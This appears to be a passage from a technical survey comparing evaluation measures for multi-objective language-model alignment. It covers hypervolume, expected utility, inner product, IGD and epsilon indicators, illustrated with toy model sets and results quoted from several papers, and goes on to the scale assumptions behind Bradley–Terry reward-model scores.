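*MORL-Prompt* (Jafari, Mekala et al., 2024) uses the zero vector as the reference point in all its experiments. It trains a small model to write prompts that make a language model do well on several goals at once, such as rewriting a sentence in Shakespearean English while preserving its content and sounding positive. Classifiers score two of these three goals. When a score is a probability, zero is a natural choice because no output can score below it. A reward model's zero is an arbitrary result of its training, and some language models may score below it.

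Jafari and colleagues apply hypervolume to sampled sentences rather than to models, and they point out that a single outlier can then determine the result. For example, nine sentences at (0.3, 0.3) and one at (0.9, 0.9) have a hypervolume of 0.81, but without the last sentence it would be 0.09. Their alternative is to multiply each sentence's scores and average the products, which gives 0.162 here. In their style-transfer experiment, training on this average produced more balanced results than training on hypervolume. Outliers affect the score vectors of models less because each vector averages over many responses, but a setting whose average is high by chance can still add a large rectangle to the hypervolume.

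*APEX* (2026) uses the base model, from which training started, as the reference point. The paper is about generating images from text, and each method produces one model, scored on four goals: legible text, human preference, freedom from distortion, and beauty. For a single model, hypervolume is the product of its gains over the reference point. The paper divides each score by a fixed number, such as 5 or 10, to put the goals on similar scales, then multiplies the gains.

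| Model | Text accuracy | Human preference | Image quality | Aesthetics | Hypervolume (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | – |
| Trained on text only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.00 |
| Trained on preference only | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.11 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 | 0.41 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 | 4.49 |

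The model trained only on text has the largest gain in text accuracy, but its hypervolume is zero because it is slightly worse than the base model on image quality and aesthetics. The 0.01 drop in image quality alone would have made the hypervolume zero. Each model comes from a single training run, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

With this reference point, a model adds to the hypervolume only if it beats the base model on every goal. That may suit an upgrade to an existing product, but it excludes most specialists. If the base model in the running example scored (2, 2), both members of A would fall below it on one goal, so A would have a hypervolume of 0 and B would have 2. The safest model would add nothing because it is less helpful than the base model.

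Another option is to derive the reference point from the data, for instance by taking the worst score on each goal and subtracting a tenth of the range between the worst and best scores. Every model then lies above the reference point, and if the scores on a goal are shifted or rescaled, the point changes with them.

The drawback is that adding a third method can change which of the other two scores higher. With only A and B in the comparison, scores on each goal run from 1 to 5. The reference point is a tenth of that range, 0.4, below the worst score on each goal, at (0.6, 0.6), and B wins by 8.16 to 3.36. Adding a method C with models at (5, −2) and (−2, 5) lowers the worst score on each goal to −2 and widens the range to 7, so the reference point moves to (−2.7, −2.7). A then wins by 43.29 to 38.19.

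A now beats B, although neither set has changed and we have learned nothing about either from C. A dominates C, so C is not a serious competitor. A single failed training run could have the same effect. Researchers who use this rule need to choose the reference point from an agreed group of models and keep it fixed when they add others.

A comparison also has to use the same reference point for all the methods. If each set had its own, A's would still be (0.6, 0.6), but B's scores run only from 3 to 3.5, so its point would be (2.95, 2.95). A's hypervolume would then be 3.36 and B's 0.05, mostly because A's lowest scores are lower than B's.

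### The definitions in *PARM* and *UniARM*

Two recent papers on multi-objective alignment, *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), give a definition of hypervolume that is wrong for scores if read literally. Each presents a small reward model that guides a larger, unchanged language model token by token, according to the user's preference weights. Each paper evaluates its method at 11 settings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and at 36 when it adds humour.

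Let $q$ be a score vector in the set and $z$ the reference point. Lin and colleagues define hypervolume as the size of the region of points $p$ for which $q \prec p \prec z$. This is correct if $\prec$ means "dominates" and higher scores are better, because the model then beats $p$ and $p$ beats the reference point. But the paper defines dominance with lower values as better, which suits losses, not rewards. Xie and colleagues write $q \le p \le z$. If these are ordinary inequalities, the region lies above the models' scores and below the reference point.

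Implementing the literal version would give meaningless scores. With the reference point at (0, 0), both sets score zero because no point is above A's or B's models and below zero. With the reference point at (6, 6), A scores 9 and B scores 8.75, but a single worthless model at (0, 0) scores 36. For rewards, the inequalities need to be reversed to $z \le p \le q$, as in Jafari and colleagues' definition.

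The mistake is probably only in the printed formula. Most of the optimisation literature defines hypervolume for quantities to be minimised, and the definition is easy to copy without adapting it to quantities to be maximised. Lin and colleagues also report that PARM's front encloses the largest area on their chart, which is consistent with it having the largest hypervolume.

Neither definition gives a value for the reference point $z$, which is a bigger obstacle for readers. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Lin and colleagues report a hypervolume of 113.38 for PARM and 99.34 for GenARM, an earlier method that trains a separate guide for each goal. They describe this as a 14.1% improvement. Without $z$, readers cannot reproduce these figures or work out whether another reasonable reference point would shrink PARM's lead or reverse it.

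Xie and colleagues ran the same methods again, with responses of at most 512 tokens instead of 1,024:

| Method | Hypervolume in *PARM* | Hypervolume in *UniARM* |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 68.54 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 88.73 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 97.68 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 108.95 |
| UniARM | – | 129.16 |

MOD trains one model per goal and combines their predictions for each token. The methods rank in the same order in both papers, and the values are close enough to suggest similar reference points. However, PARM's hypervolume is 3.9% lower in Xie and colleagues' runs than in the original paper, a larger drop than for any other method. UniARM's lead over PARM is 18.5% in those runs but would be 13.9% against PARM's original figure. Hypervolumes from different papers are not safe to compare unless the reference point, scorers, prompts and length limits all match.

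### What the area means to users

Hayes and colleagues argue that the user's utility should be central at every step from defining a problem to choosing a solution. From this point of view, one can object that hypervolume is hard to interpret and does not fit users who weigh the goals linearly.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a robot that knocks over a vase. If the robot has a single combined objective, the best explanation it can give is that avoiding the vase would have lowered the value by 3.451. The owner learns very little from that. An explanation in terms of separate goals, such as the risk to the vase and the risk to the dog, would be much more useful. Hayes and colleagues are criticizing the single combined reward, but a gain of 14 in hypervolume is no more informative, because it could come from better specialists, better compromises or a more even spread.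 With the reference point at (0, 0), a single model at (3, 4) has a hypervolume of 12, the same as B's two models.

Percentages are not much easier to interpret. B leads A by 33% when the reference point is (0, 0) and by 143% when it is (0.6, 0.6). The percentages also grow with the number of goals, because hypervolume multiplies the gains on each goal. On helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, PARM's hypervolume was 85% larger than GenARM's, at 82.12 against 44.38. Moving every score about 23% further from the reference point would produce the same increase. With two goals, PARM's 14.1% lead corresponds to about 7% on each goal.

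The second objection is that a new model can raise a set's hypervolume even if no linear user would choose it. A linear user adds up the goals with fixed weights, as Lee and colleagues assume when they train MAESTRO on a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose that A gains a third model at (2.5, 2.5). Under any weights, this model scores 2.5 and at least one of A's specialists scores 3 or more, so no linear user would choose the new model. But it raises A's hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), from 9 to 11.25, an increase of 25%. Hypervolume and linear users' preferences can also disagree in practice. In Lin and colleagues' results, GenARM had a larger hypervolume than MOD but a much lower score on the inner product measure (0.80 against 2.15), which is designed for linear users.

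Defenders of hypervolume can reply that it never contradicts dominance, so a set that is worse for everyone never gets a higher score. Hypervolume also increases with any improvement above the reference point, including those that a measure for linear users would miss. The model at (2.5, 2.5) is an improvement for someone who needs at least 2 on both goals, because neither specialist meets that requirement. Hayes and colleagues themselves stress that linear utility cannot represent all human preferences.

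The reply is sound, but it does not help in choosing between A and B. Neither set dominates the other, so a measure that agrees with dominance could rank either one first. Choosing between them by hypervolume requires an argument that the area itself is a good measure of quality.

The minimum requirements offer one way to do so. If users' requirements are spread evenly over the square from (0, 0) to (5, 5), which has an area of 25, A can satisfy 9/25 of them, or 36%, and B 12/25, or 48%. If the requirements are spread evenly from (−2, −2) to (5, 5), A can satisfy 67% and B 61%. This gives hypervolume a clear meaning for users who have firm minimums and do not care about anything beyond them. It also makes the assumption of an even spread explicit and easy to question. Real requirements are unlikely to follow it, since few people would accept extremely harmful answers in exchange for a little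 more helpfulness.

### Choosing a reference point

There is little published advice on choosing the reference point. Li and colleagues, who reviewed 95 software engineering studies, write that it "remains unclear" how to set parameters like this one, particularly when the decision-maker has preferences. Theory does not settle the question either. For straight fronts with two goals, mathematicians know how the reference point affects the best position of the outer models. For three goals, the results mainly concern whether any reference point can guarantee that the best set includes the extremes.

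Li and colleagues insist that an evaluation should reflect what the decision-maker wants. In software product configuration, one of their examples, a product has to be correct before its cost or features matter. Many studies use hypervolume and treat these goals equally, so a set of invalid products can score well by being cheap and having many features. Similarly, an unsafe assistant can score well by being very helpful.

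If there is a minimum acceptable level of harmlessness, it is natural to set the reference point there. Suppose a company will not release a model that scores below 2 on harmlessness but has no minimum for helpfulness above zero. With the reference point at (0, 2), A's helpful specialist contributes nothing and its safe specialist contributes 3, while B has 5. Hypervolume no longer strictly agrees with dominance below that level, but this is deliberate, since the company does not care which of two unacceptable models is better.

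Without such a minimum, it is safer to put the reference point slightly below the worst scores a usable model could plausibly have. This avoids excluding legitimate models and keeps the extremes from dominating the hypervolume. Researchers can base the point on earlier models or a pilot run, and fix it before they see the results. They need to publish it in the same units as the scores. If they later shift or rescale the scores, they have to change the point in the same way.

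As a further check, Tu and colleagues suggest weighting parts of the score space differently and seeing how each method does in each part. If each point in the space stands for a user's minimum requirements, its weight represents how common those requirements are. A company could, for example, give little weight to requirements that are very lax about harm. The weights replace the assumption that requirements are evenly spread with an explicit estimate, which someone still has to make.

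Researchers can show how much the result depends on the reference point by repeating the calculation with several others. For A and B, they could report that, among reference points below all four models, B has the larger hypervolume if the two coordinates add up to more than −2, and A does if they add up to less.

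## Measures based on user weights, distance and spread

Hypervolume depends on how wide a range of minimum requirements a set of models can meet. Other measures are based on the scores that users with different priorities would get, the distance between sets, or how evenly a set's models are spaced. Some of these measures rank A above B, others do the reverse, and a few can rank a set higher even when it is worse for everyone.

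### The best model for each user

A linear user with weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness values a model at $wh+(1-w)s$, where $h$ and $s$ are its two scores. If users can choose freely from a set $S$, each takes the model with the highest weighted score. Expected utility is the average of these scores over all users:

$$EU(S)=\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{(h,s)\in S}\big(wh+(1-w)s\big)\Big].$$

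Users who care more about helpfulness choose (5, 1) from A, and users who care more about harmlessness choose (1, 5). Let $d=|w-0.5|$ be the distance between a user's weight and an even split. The user's utility is $3+4d$ from A and $3.25+0.5d$ from B. If users' weights are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the average distance is 0.25, so expected utility is higher for A (4) than for B (3.375), although B has the larger hypervolume from (0, 0).

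B is better only for users with weights between 3/7 and 4/7, who make up one user in seven. A has the higher expected utility whenever the average distance from an even split is more than 1/14 (about 0.07), so B would have the higher expected utility only if nearly everyone wanted an almost equal balance.

Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers who fix the weights in advance are making assumptions about the preferences of the people who should decide. Assuming an even spread of users is one example, even if it looks neutral. Hayes and colleagues also note that outcomes can depend nonlinearly on weights, so doubling the weight on a goal may not double the result. Users who know what outcome they want may therefore not know which weights to choose.

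Expected utility never ranks a set below one that it dominates, but it can miss an improvement. Adding a model at (2.5, 2.5) to A leaves expected utility at 4, because no linear user would choose the new model. One argument is that nothing is lost, because a provider could answer each request with one of A's specialists, chosen by coin toss, and get average scores of (3, 3), which dominate (2.5, 2.5). Zhong and colleagues use this kind of mixing to prove that linear weights can reach the whole Pareto front, provided the model is flexible enough. Lee and colleagues call that condition an idealisation for any single network. The argument also applies only to averages, since the coin toss would send about half of all harmful requests to the barely safe specialist.

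### The model that users actually get

The inner product measure uses the model that a method returns for each user's weights, whether or not it is the best one for that user. If $(h_w,s_w)$ is the score vector of the model returned for weight $w$, then

$$IP=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\big(w\,h_w+(1-w)\,s_w\big),$$

where the sum covers the $n$ weights tested.

Suppose researchers test A with two user requests, one for pure helpfulness and one for pure harmlessness. If A returns the right specialist each time, both users get 5, so the inner product is 5. If it swaps the specialists, both users get 1, and the inner product falls to 1. The hypervolume stays the same because the set still contains the same two models. Expected utility also stays the same because it assumes that users find the right model themselves.

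At the same weights, the inner product cannot exceed expected utility. The difference between them is the loss from poor steering, which is 4 points for the reversed version of A. Researchers can calculate both from the same score table without generating more responses.

Whether expected utility or the inner product is more realistic depends on how people use the system. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to find the weights that suit a given user. They suggest that users try several, since changing the weights of their model takes almost no computation. Expected utility is closer to the experience of a user who does this, while the inner product is closer to that of a user who enters one setting and keeps it. Only expected utility applies to a method like HaM, whose models have no assigned weights.

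The inner product can favour a dominated set. For example, a set with models at (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives both extreme users a score of 2 if it returns the right model to each, while the reversed version of A gives them 1. A dominates this set, but users of the reversed version are worse off until someone fixes the steering.

### The user served worst

Lee and colleagues prove that an average score can rise while some users lose out. For example, suppose a change to a model raises the weighted score of 90% of users by one point and lowers it by one point for the remaining 10%, who already had the lowest scores. The average rises by 0.8 points, but the lowest score falls by one point.

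They therefore report two further measures. The minimum scalarized return is the lowest weighted score at any of the tested weights, and the preference gap is the highest weighted score minus the lowest. If each user gets the best model in the set, the results for A and B are:

| Set | Average user | Worst-served user | Best-served user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 3.375 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 0.25 |

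Set A is better on average, but set B is better for the worst-served user. For both sets, that user is the one who weighs helpfulness and harmlessness equally.

However, a low weighted score does not necessarily mean that a method has served a user badly. A user who cares only about helpfulness can get 5 from a specialist, while one with equal weights has to accept a compromise whichever method they use. It may be fairer to compare each user's score with the best that any tested method offers that user. A's largest shortfall is then 0.25 points, at equal weights, and B's is 1.5 points, at the extremes, so A now does better than B for its worst-served user. Lee and colleagues' theory uses a similar quantity, the gap between one steerable model and the best result attainable for each set of weights. A practical drawback is that the shortfalls can change whenever researchers add another method.

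The preference gap is hard to interpret by itself. A model that ignores the weights and always scores (3, 3) has a gap of 0, which is better than the gap of either A or B. Lee and colleagues make the same point and interpret the gap together with the minimum return and the front.

### One point of helpfulness for one of harmlessness

All of these measures add helpfulness to harmlessness, so they depend on the units of both. With equal weights, a model with helpfulness 2 and harmlessness 5 scores 3.5 and beats a model at (3, 3), which scores 3. If researchers multiply all helpfulness scores by three, the models move to (6, 5) and (9, 3), and the second wins by 6 to 5.5. A change of units does not affect the ranking by hypervolume.

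"Equal weights" therefore means little until someone decides how much a point on each scale is worth. When Lee and colleagues calculate the inner product for humour and helpfulness, they add the raw output of a humour classifier to the score of a reward model, so a point on each counts the same. Neither scorer was trained to make those points equivalent.

Some measures depend on where the zero of each scale is set. Adding 2 to every helpfulness score raises the expected utility of both A and B by 1 if users' weights are evenly spread, so A stays ahead. But the same change reverses the ranking by worst-served user, because users who care more about helpfulness gain more from it. B's worst-served user is now the one who cares only about harmlessness and still gets 3.5, while A's is still the one with equal weights, who now gets 4. Since pairwise training does not determine the level of a reward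 model's scores, a ranking by minimum return or by the preference gap could depend on an arbitrary constant. Shortfalls from the best available method are unaffected, because the constant cancels out for each user.

### The R2 family

R2 indicators extend the idea of expected utility to users who are not linear. Researchers choose a family of utility functions, find the best value that the set offers under each one, and average the results. With linear functions, this gives expected utility again. A common alternative, the weighted Tchebycheff function, starts from an ideal point $(z_h,z_s)$ that is at least as good as every model on both goals. It weights a model's shortfall on each goal and counts only the larger one:

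$$R2(S)=\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\min_{(h,s)\in S}\max\big(w(z_h-h),\,(1-w)(z_s-s)\big)\Big].$$

Lower scores are better. With evenly spread weights and an ideal point of (5, 5), A scores 1 and B scores about 1.14. A still leads, but this version of R2 can also improve when a set gains a compromise model that linear users would never choose. For example, adding the model at (2.5, 2.5) to A lowers its score from 1 to 0.91. For a user with equal weights, the weighted shortfall falls from 2 to 1.25.

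Like hypervolume's reference point, the ideal point is hard to choose, because the best attainable reward is usually unknown. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues found the Tchebycheff function less suitable for training on reward-model scores than for direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses and has a known best value of zero.

### How far one set is from covering another

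The additive epsilon indicator avoids assumptions about users by comparing two sets directly. It is the smallest number of points that one would have to add to all of X's scores, on both goals, so that X covers Y. In other words, X would then have a model at least as good as each model in Y:

$$I(X,Y)=\max_{y\in Y}\,\min_{x\in X}\,\max_i\,(y_i-x_i).$$

A needs 2 points to cover B. Its safe specialist needs 2 more points of helpfulness to cover B's model at (3, 3.5), and by symmetry A also needs 2 points to cover the model at (3.5, 3). B needs 1.5 points to cover A, because its safer model scores 3.5 on harmlessness and A's safe specialist scores 5. B has a slight advantage because it needs fewer points.

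X dominates Y exactly when $I(X,Y)$ is zero or less and $I(Y,X)$ is positive. Both values are positive for A and B, so neither set dominates. Adding the extra model at (4, 4) to A would lower $I(A,B)$ to −0.5. A would then dominate B, and would still cover B if all of A's scores dropped by half a point. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) contrasts this measure with hypervolume, which cannot establish that one set dominates another.

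Changing the units of the scores changes the two numbers, but not whether they show that one set dominates the other. If helpfulness scores are tripled, A needs 2.5 points to cover B, and B needs 4.5 to cover A, so the advantage moves to A. Zitzler and colleagues define their main version with ratios instead of differences, which requires positive scores. The additive version suits reward models better because their scores can be negative.

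Coverage, an older measure for pairs of sets, is the share of one set's models that the other set matches or beats. It is zero in both directions for A and B. Like the epsilon indicator, it shows that neither set dominates the other, but it does not show how close either comes to doing so.

### Measures that need a known front

Researchers can also compare each set with the true Pareto front. *Revisiting Norm Optimization for Multi-Objective Black-Box Problems* (2018) describes an epsilon indicator that measures how far the front would have to move for the set to cover it. The indicator never ranks a set above one that dominates it, but it can give both the same score. For example, if the front were the single point (5, 5), with helpfulness listed first, models at (1, 4) and (1, 3) would both be 4 points short, because each is furthest behind on helpfulness.

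Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from each point on the front to the nearest model in the set. Generational distance instead averages the distance from each model to the front, so a set with just one model scores perfectly if that model lies on the front.

*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that such measures require the true front or a suitable approximation. Since the true front is unknown for language models, Zhong and colleagues use models trained separately for each set of weights as an empirical upper bound. In their results, Panacea produced a better front than these models did, so the models were not an upper bound.

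A common substitute is to combine all the sets under comparison and keep the undominated models. For A and B, this gives a front of four models. Each set contains two of them and is 2.5 points from each of the other two, so both have an IGD of 1.25. The sets tie partly because IGD uses ordinary distance, which also counts differences where a model is better than the point on the front. For instance, A's safe specialist is further from (3, 3.5) because it is *more* harmless.

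This flaw can make a dominated set look better. Suppose researchers take A's two models as the front and compare two new sets, X = {(3, 4), (4, 3)} and Y = {(1, 4), (4, 1)}. X dominates Y, but X's IGD is 2.24 and Y's is 1. Y's models are closer to A's specialists because they score lower on their weaker goal.

A modified version, IGD+, counts only the goals on which a model falls short. With A's models as the front, X and Y both score 1. IGD+ can therefore give two sets the same score when one is better, but it does not rank the worse set higher. With the combined front of four models, A scores 1 and B scores 0.75, so B ranks higher.

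The choice of front is still a weakness of IGD+. If another method contributes an undominated model, the combined front changes, which can change the ranking of the existing methods. IGD and IGD+ also combine distances on both goals, so they need a common unit for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Evenly spaced models

Sparsity and spacing describe how a set's models are distributed. Zhong and colleagues define sparsity as the average squared distance between neighbouring models, divided by the number of goals. Spacing is the standard deviation of the distance from each model to its nearest neighbour. Lower values count as better for both.

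Set A has a sparsity of 16 and set B has a sparsity of 0.25. Both have a spacing of 0, because the nearest-neighbour distances in a set of two models are always equal. A set with models at (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.9) has a sparsity of 0.01, which is far better than B's, although both of its models are worse than B's on both goals. A steerable model that gave the same responses at every setting would have a perfect score of 0 for both sparsity and spacing.

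Evenly spaced models are useful if the set also covers a wide range, because small changes in the weights then produce small changes in behaviour. But a set that has shrunk to a point can score as well on the spacing measures as a wide one. Zitzler and colleagues reviewed several measures of diversity and concluded that in general none of them supports any claim about dominance.

The results for Panacea and Rewarded Soups show how this can affect a comparison. Zhong and colleagues trained both methods on BeaverTails with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness:

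| Starting model | Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Sparsity | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Rewarded Soups | 517.28 | 11.26 | 7392.91 | 329.53 |
| Llama 1 | Panacea | 915.04 | 14.27 | 2758.59 | 207.19 |
| Llama 2 | Rewarded Soups | 519.38 | 8.59 | 890.40 | 90.38 |
| Llama 2 | Panacea | 840.45 | 14.68 | 5332.88 | 275.70 |

With Llama 1, Panacea scores better on all four measures. With Llama 2, Rewarded Soups scores better on sparsity and spacing, although Panacea leads by 62% on hypervolume and 71% on the inner product. A shorter front could explain Rewarded Soups' better sparsity and spacing, since its models would be closer together.

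The absolute values are hard to interpret. The researchers multiplied their reward models' outputs by 5 to match those of an earlier project. This multiplies the inner product by 5 and the hypervolume by 25. Sparsity and spacing seem to include further scaling. In related experiments where the two scores are accuracies between 0 and 1, the paper gives a spacing of 2.88 for Rewarded Soups. No two models could be more than 1.41 apart on those scores, so the printed formula cannot have produced that value from the unscaled accuracies. The comparisons within each column can still be valid if both methods' results were scaled the same way.

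### Why several numbers do not settle the matter

Reporting one measure of distance, another of spread, and perhaps a few more is not enough to solve these problems. Zitzler and colleagues proved in 2003 that, with two or more goals and no limit on the size of the sets, any procedure that reduces each set to a list of $k$ single-set indicators and compares the two lists will sometimes be wrong about whether one set dominates the other.

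Their proof begins with a line that slopes downwards across the chart, so that no point on it dominates another. Any selection of points from this line is a possible set. There are more such selections than lists of $k$ numbers, even though both are infinite, so two different sets, X and Y, must share a list. One of them, say X, contains a model that the other lacks. If X also contains other models, it dominates the set that contains only this model, whereas Y does not. The procedure has the same numbers for X and Y, so it must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them. A similar argument covers sets with a single model.

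The theorem does not apply when sets have a maximum size, which is technically true in every real comparison of language models. In that case, a single number can encode all of a set's scores by interleaving their digits. One could recover the scores from this number and check dominance, but a higher number would not mean a better set. A second theorem covers more natural indicators, which never give a lower value to a set that is at least as good. Detecting dominance with these takes at least as many indicators as there are goals, even when each set contains just one model. For helpfulness and harmlessness, that means at least two numbers per model, which is no fewer than the score vector contains.

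So if X has a larger hypervolume than Y, and the reference point is below every model, this shows only that Y does not dominate X. The theorem does not apply to the epsilon indicator because it is calculated from both sets at once. With two goals and eleven settings per method, checking dominance directly means comparing at most 121 pairs of models, so there is little reason to infer it from summary numbers.

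### Four measures and four different winners

Lee and colleagues report hypervolume and three measures based on user weights for five methods, averaged over five random seeds. The tables below also include the score of the best-served weights, which is the minimum return plus the preference gap. The results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails are:

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-served | Best-served | Gap |
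|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.790 | 0.976 | 0.293 | 2.325 | 2.032 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 | 1.124 | 0.407 | 2.410 | 2.003 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.603 | 0.828 | 0.024 | 2.186 | 2.162 |
| Panacea | 7.717 | 0.766 | 0.315 | 1.560 | 1.245 |
| MAESTRO | 10.590 | 1.320 | 0.760 | 1.921 | 1.161 |

MAESTRO ranks first on all four reported measures. It does so again for humour and helpfulness, where its hypervolume is 8.867, compared with 6.976 for second-placed Bone Soups. The measures make very different assumptions, so MAESTRO's first place does not depend on which one is chosen, although three of the four use the same scale for weighing the goals.

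In the best-served column, MAESTRO scores 1.921, lower than every other method except Panacea. Its advantage therefore comes from the weights that other methods serve poorly, which its training targets. This also complicates the claim that MAESTRO dominates Rewards-in-Context, which scores 2.186 for its best-served weights. Either MAESTRO's set contains a model that scores at least 2.186 for those weights and MAESTRO returns a different one, or Rewards-in-Context has at least one model that MAESTRO does not match.

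On Reddit summaries, where the goals are summary quality and faithfulness to the post, the measures disagree:

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-served | Best-served | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.684 | 1.958 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.072 | 2.256 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.080 | 1.324 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 2.521 | 3.139 |
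| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 1.871 | 2.153 |

MAESTRO has the largest hypervolume, Panacea the highest inner product, Bone Soups the best minimum return and Rewards-in-Context the smallest gap. MAESTRO's hypervolume is only 0.008 larger than that of Bone Soups, much less than the standard deviation of 0.111 between MAESTRO's own runs. Rewards-in-Context has the smallest gap mainly because its best result across user weights is worse than every other method's best.

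Panacea has the lowest hypervolume of the five methods but the highest inner product. This can happen when a method does very well on one goal and poorly on the other. For example, a model at (9, 0.2) has a hypervolume of only 1.8 from (0, 0), because its rectangle is long and thin, but a method that returned this model for every request would have an inner product of 4.6 over evenly spread weights. A model at (3, 3) has a hypervolume of 9 but an inner product of only 3. Panacea's results fit the pattern of the first model, since it scores higher at its best-served weights and lower at its worst-served weights than any other method. It might suit someone who wants a high average, but not someone who needs acceptable results at every setting.

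The results for Panacea also differ between papers. Zhong and colleagues found it well ahead of Rewarded Soups on BeaverTails in both hypervolume and the inner product, while Lee and colleagues found it behind on both measures on the same dataset. The choice of measure doesn't explain the reversal, since both teams used the same two. However, the teams used different reward models, and Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea because they had no code that would run in their setup.

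### Which measure fits which question

Most of these measures require a common unit, meaning that one point of helpfulness and one point of harmlessness are worth the same to a user with equal weights. All except the dominance check require differences within each scale to be meaningful. In the table, "no" means that a measure never ranks a dominated set higher, though most of those marked "no" can produce a tie.

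| Measure | Question | Can it favour a dominated set? | Scale and other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | How wide a range of minimum requirements can the set meet? | No | No common unit; a reference point |
| Expected utility | How well do users do on average if each finds the best model? | No | Common unit; a distribution of user weights |
| Inner product | How well do users do on average with the model they receive? | Yes, if steering is poor | Common unit; a distribution of user weights |
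| Minimum return | What is the lowest weighted score that any user receives? | Yes, if steering is poor | Common unit and comparable zeros |
| Preference gap | How much do weighted scores differ between users? | Yes | Common unit and comparable zeros |
| R2 with Tchebycheff functions | How far are users from the ideal on the goal where they lose most? | No | Common unit; an ideal point and a distribution of user weights |
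| Epsilon indicator, both directions | Does either set dominate, and how far is each from covering the other? | No | Only the order of scores for dominance; a common unit for the distances |
| IGD | How close is the set to the front? | Yes | Common unit; a known front |
| IGD+ | How far does the set fall short of the front? | No | Common unit; a known front |
| Sparsity and spacing | How close together and how evenly spaced are the models? | Yes | Common unit |

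## Whether reward-model scores meet the assumptions

All the measures described so far average scores over prompts, subtract a reference point, or add helpfulness to harmlessness. The results are meaningful only if the scores form a scale on which these operations are valid. Pairwise training gives reward-model scores some of the necessary properties, but not all.

### Statements that survive a change of scale

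Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (IR stands for information retrieval), raise the same issue about the numbers researchers use to evaluate search engines. They classify scales by which changes to the numbers lose no information. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences also matter, so only the unit and the zero can change. On a ratio scale, such as length, the zero also has a meaning, so only the unit can change. They call a statement *meaningful* if none of the allowed changes affects whether it is true.

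Their example of a statement that fails this test compares two wineries, each with five bottles in different sweetness categories. With each category represented by its maximum sugar content, the first winery averages 14.6 and the second 14.2. Squaring all the numbers keeps the categories in the same order, but the averages become 305.8 and 534.2, so the second winery now seems to make the sweeter wine. Saying that one average is higher than another is therefore not meaningful on an ordinal scale, but it is on an interval scale, because changing the unit or zero point affects both averages in the same way.

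A model's score vector is an average over prompts, so every measure for model sets assumes that differences between the scores of individual responses are meaningful. This is true even of a dominance check, which uses only the order of the averages. The table below lists this and the other assumptions, and whether pairwise training produces scores that meet them.

| Assumption | What needs it | Does pairwise training supply it? |
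|---|---|---|
| Meaningful differences | Every measure based on average scores, including dominance | Within one prompt, if the Bradley–Terry formula is right |
| A fixed zero | Hypervolume from a reference point at zero, minimum return, preference gap | No |
| A common unit for both goals | Expected utility, inner product, R2, epsilon distances, IGD | No, only a common unit of agreement between judges |
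| Levels that are comparable across prompts | Safety thresholds, worst-case results, averages over different prompts | No |
| Units that are comparable across prompts | Every average | Only if all prompts are equally easy to judge |
| Bounded scores | A natural reference point for hypervolume or ideal point for R2 | No |

### What the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. If one adds an amount $c(x)$ to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$, this difference becomes

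$$\big(r(x,a)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,b)+c(x)\big)=r(x,a)-r(x,b),$$

so the loss stays the same. The amount $c(x)$ is called a prompt offset, and it can be different for every prompt. With 3,000 test prompts, pairwise training leaves 3,000 offsets undetermined. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out, offsets also have no effect on pairwise accuracy or on which of several responses to a prompt scores highest. Benchmarks that compare responses only within a prompt therefore cannot detect them.

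Multiplying the scores does change the loss. If judges prefer $a$ to $b$ 73% of the time, a lead of one point fits their choices exactly. Doubling the lead would predict 88%, which fits worse. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference gives

$$r(x,a)-r(x,b)=\log\frac{P(a \text{ preferred to } b)}{1-P(a \text{ preferred to } b)},$$

which is the log-odds of preference. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.72. In theory, then, pairwise training fixes both the differences within a prompt and their unit.

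In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the rewards a neural network estimates approach the true ones, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Their setup also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would give those prompts a shared constant. Usually, though, both responses in every pair answer the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant.

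The size of the differences also depends on the logistic formula. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each judge sees the true scores with some personal error, and that the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would give a different model, usually named after the psychologist Thurstone. The better response is the same under both models, but the gap between responses differs. The lead implied by a 99.9% preference is 6.9 times the lead implied by a 73.1% preference under the logistic model, but only about 5 times under Thurstone's. The choice of formula therefore matters most for very one-sided comparisons, which can have a large effect on an average.

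### What prompt offsets do to a comparison

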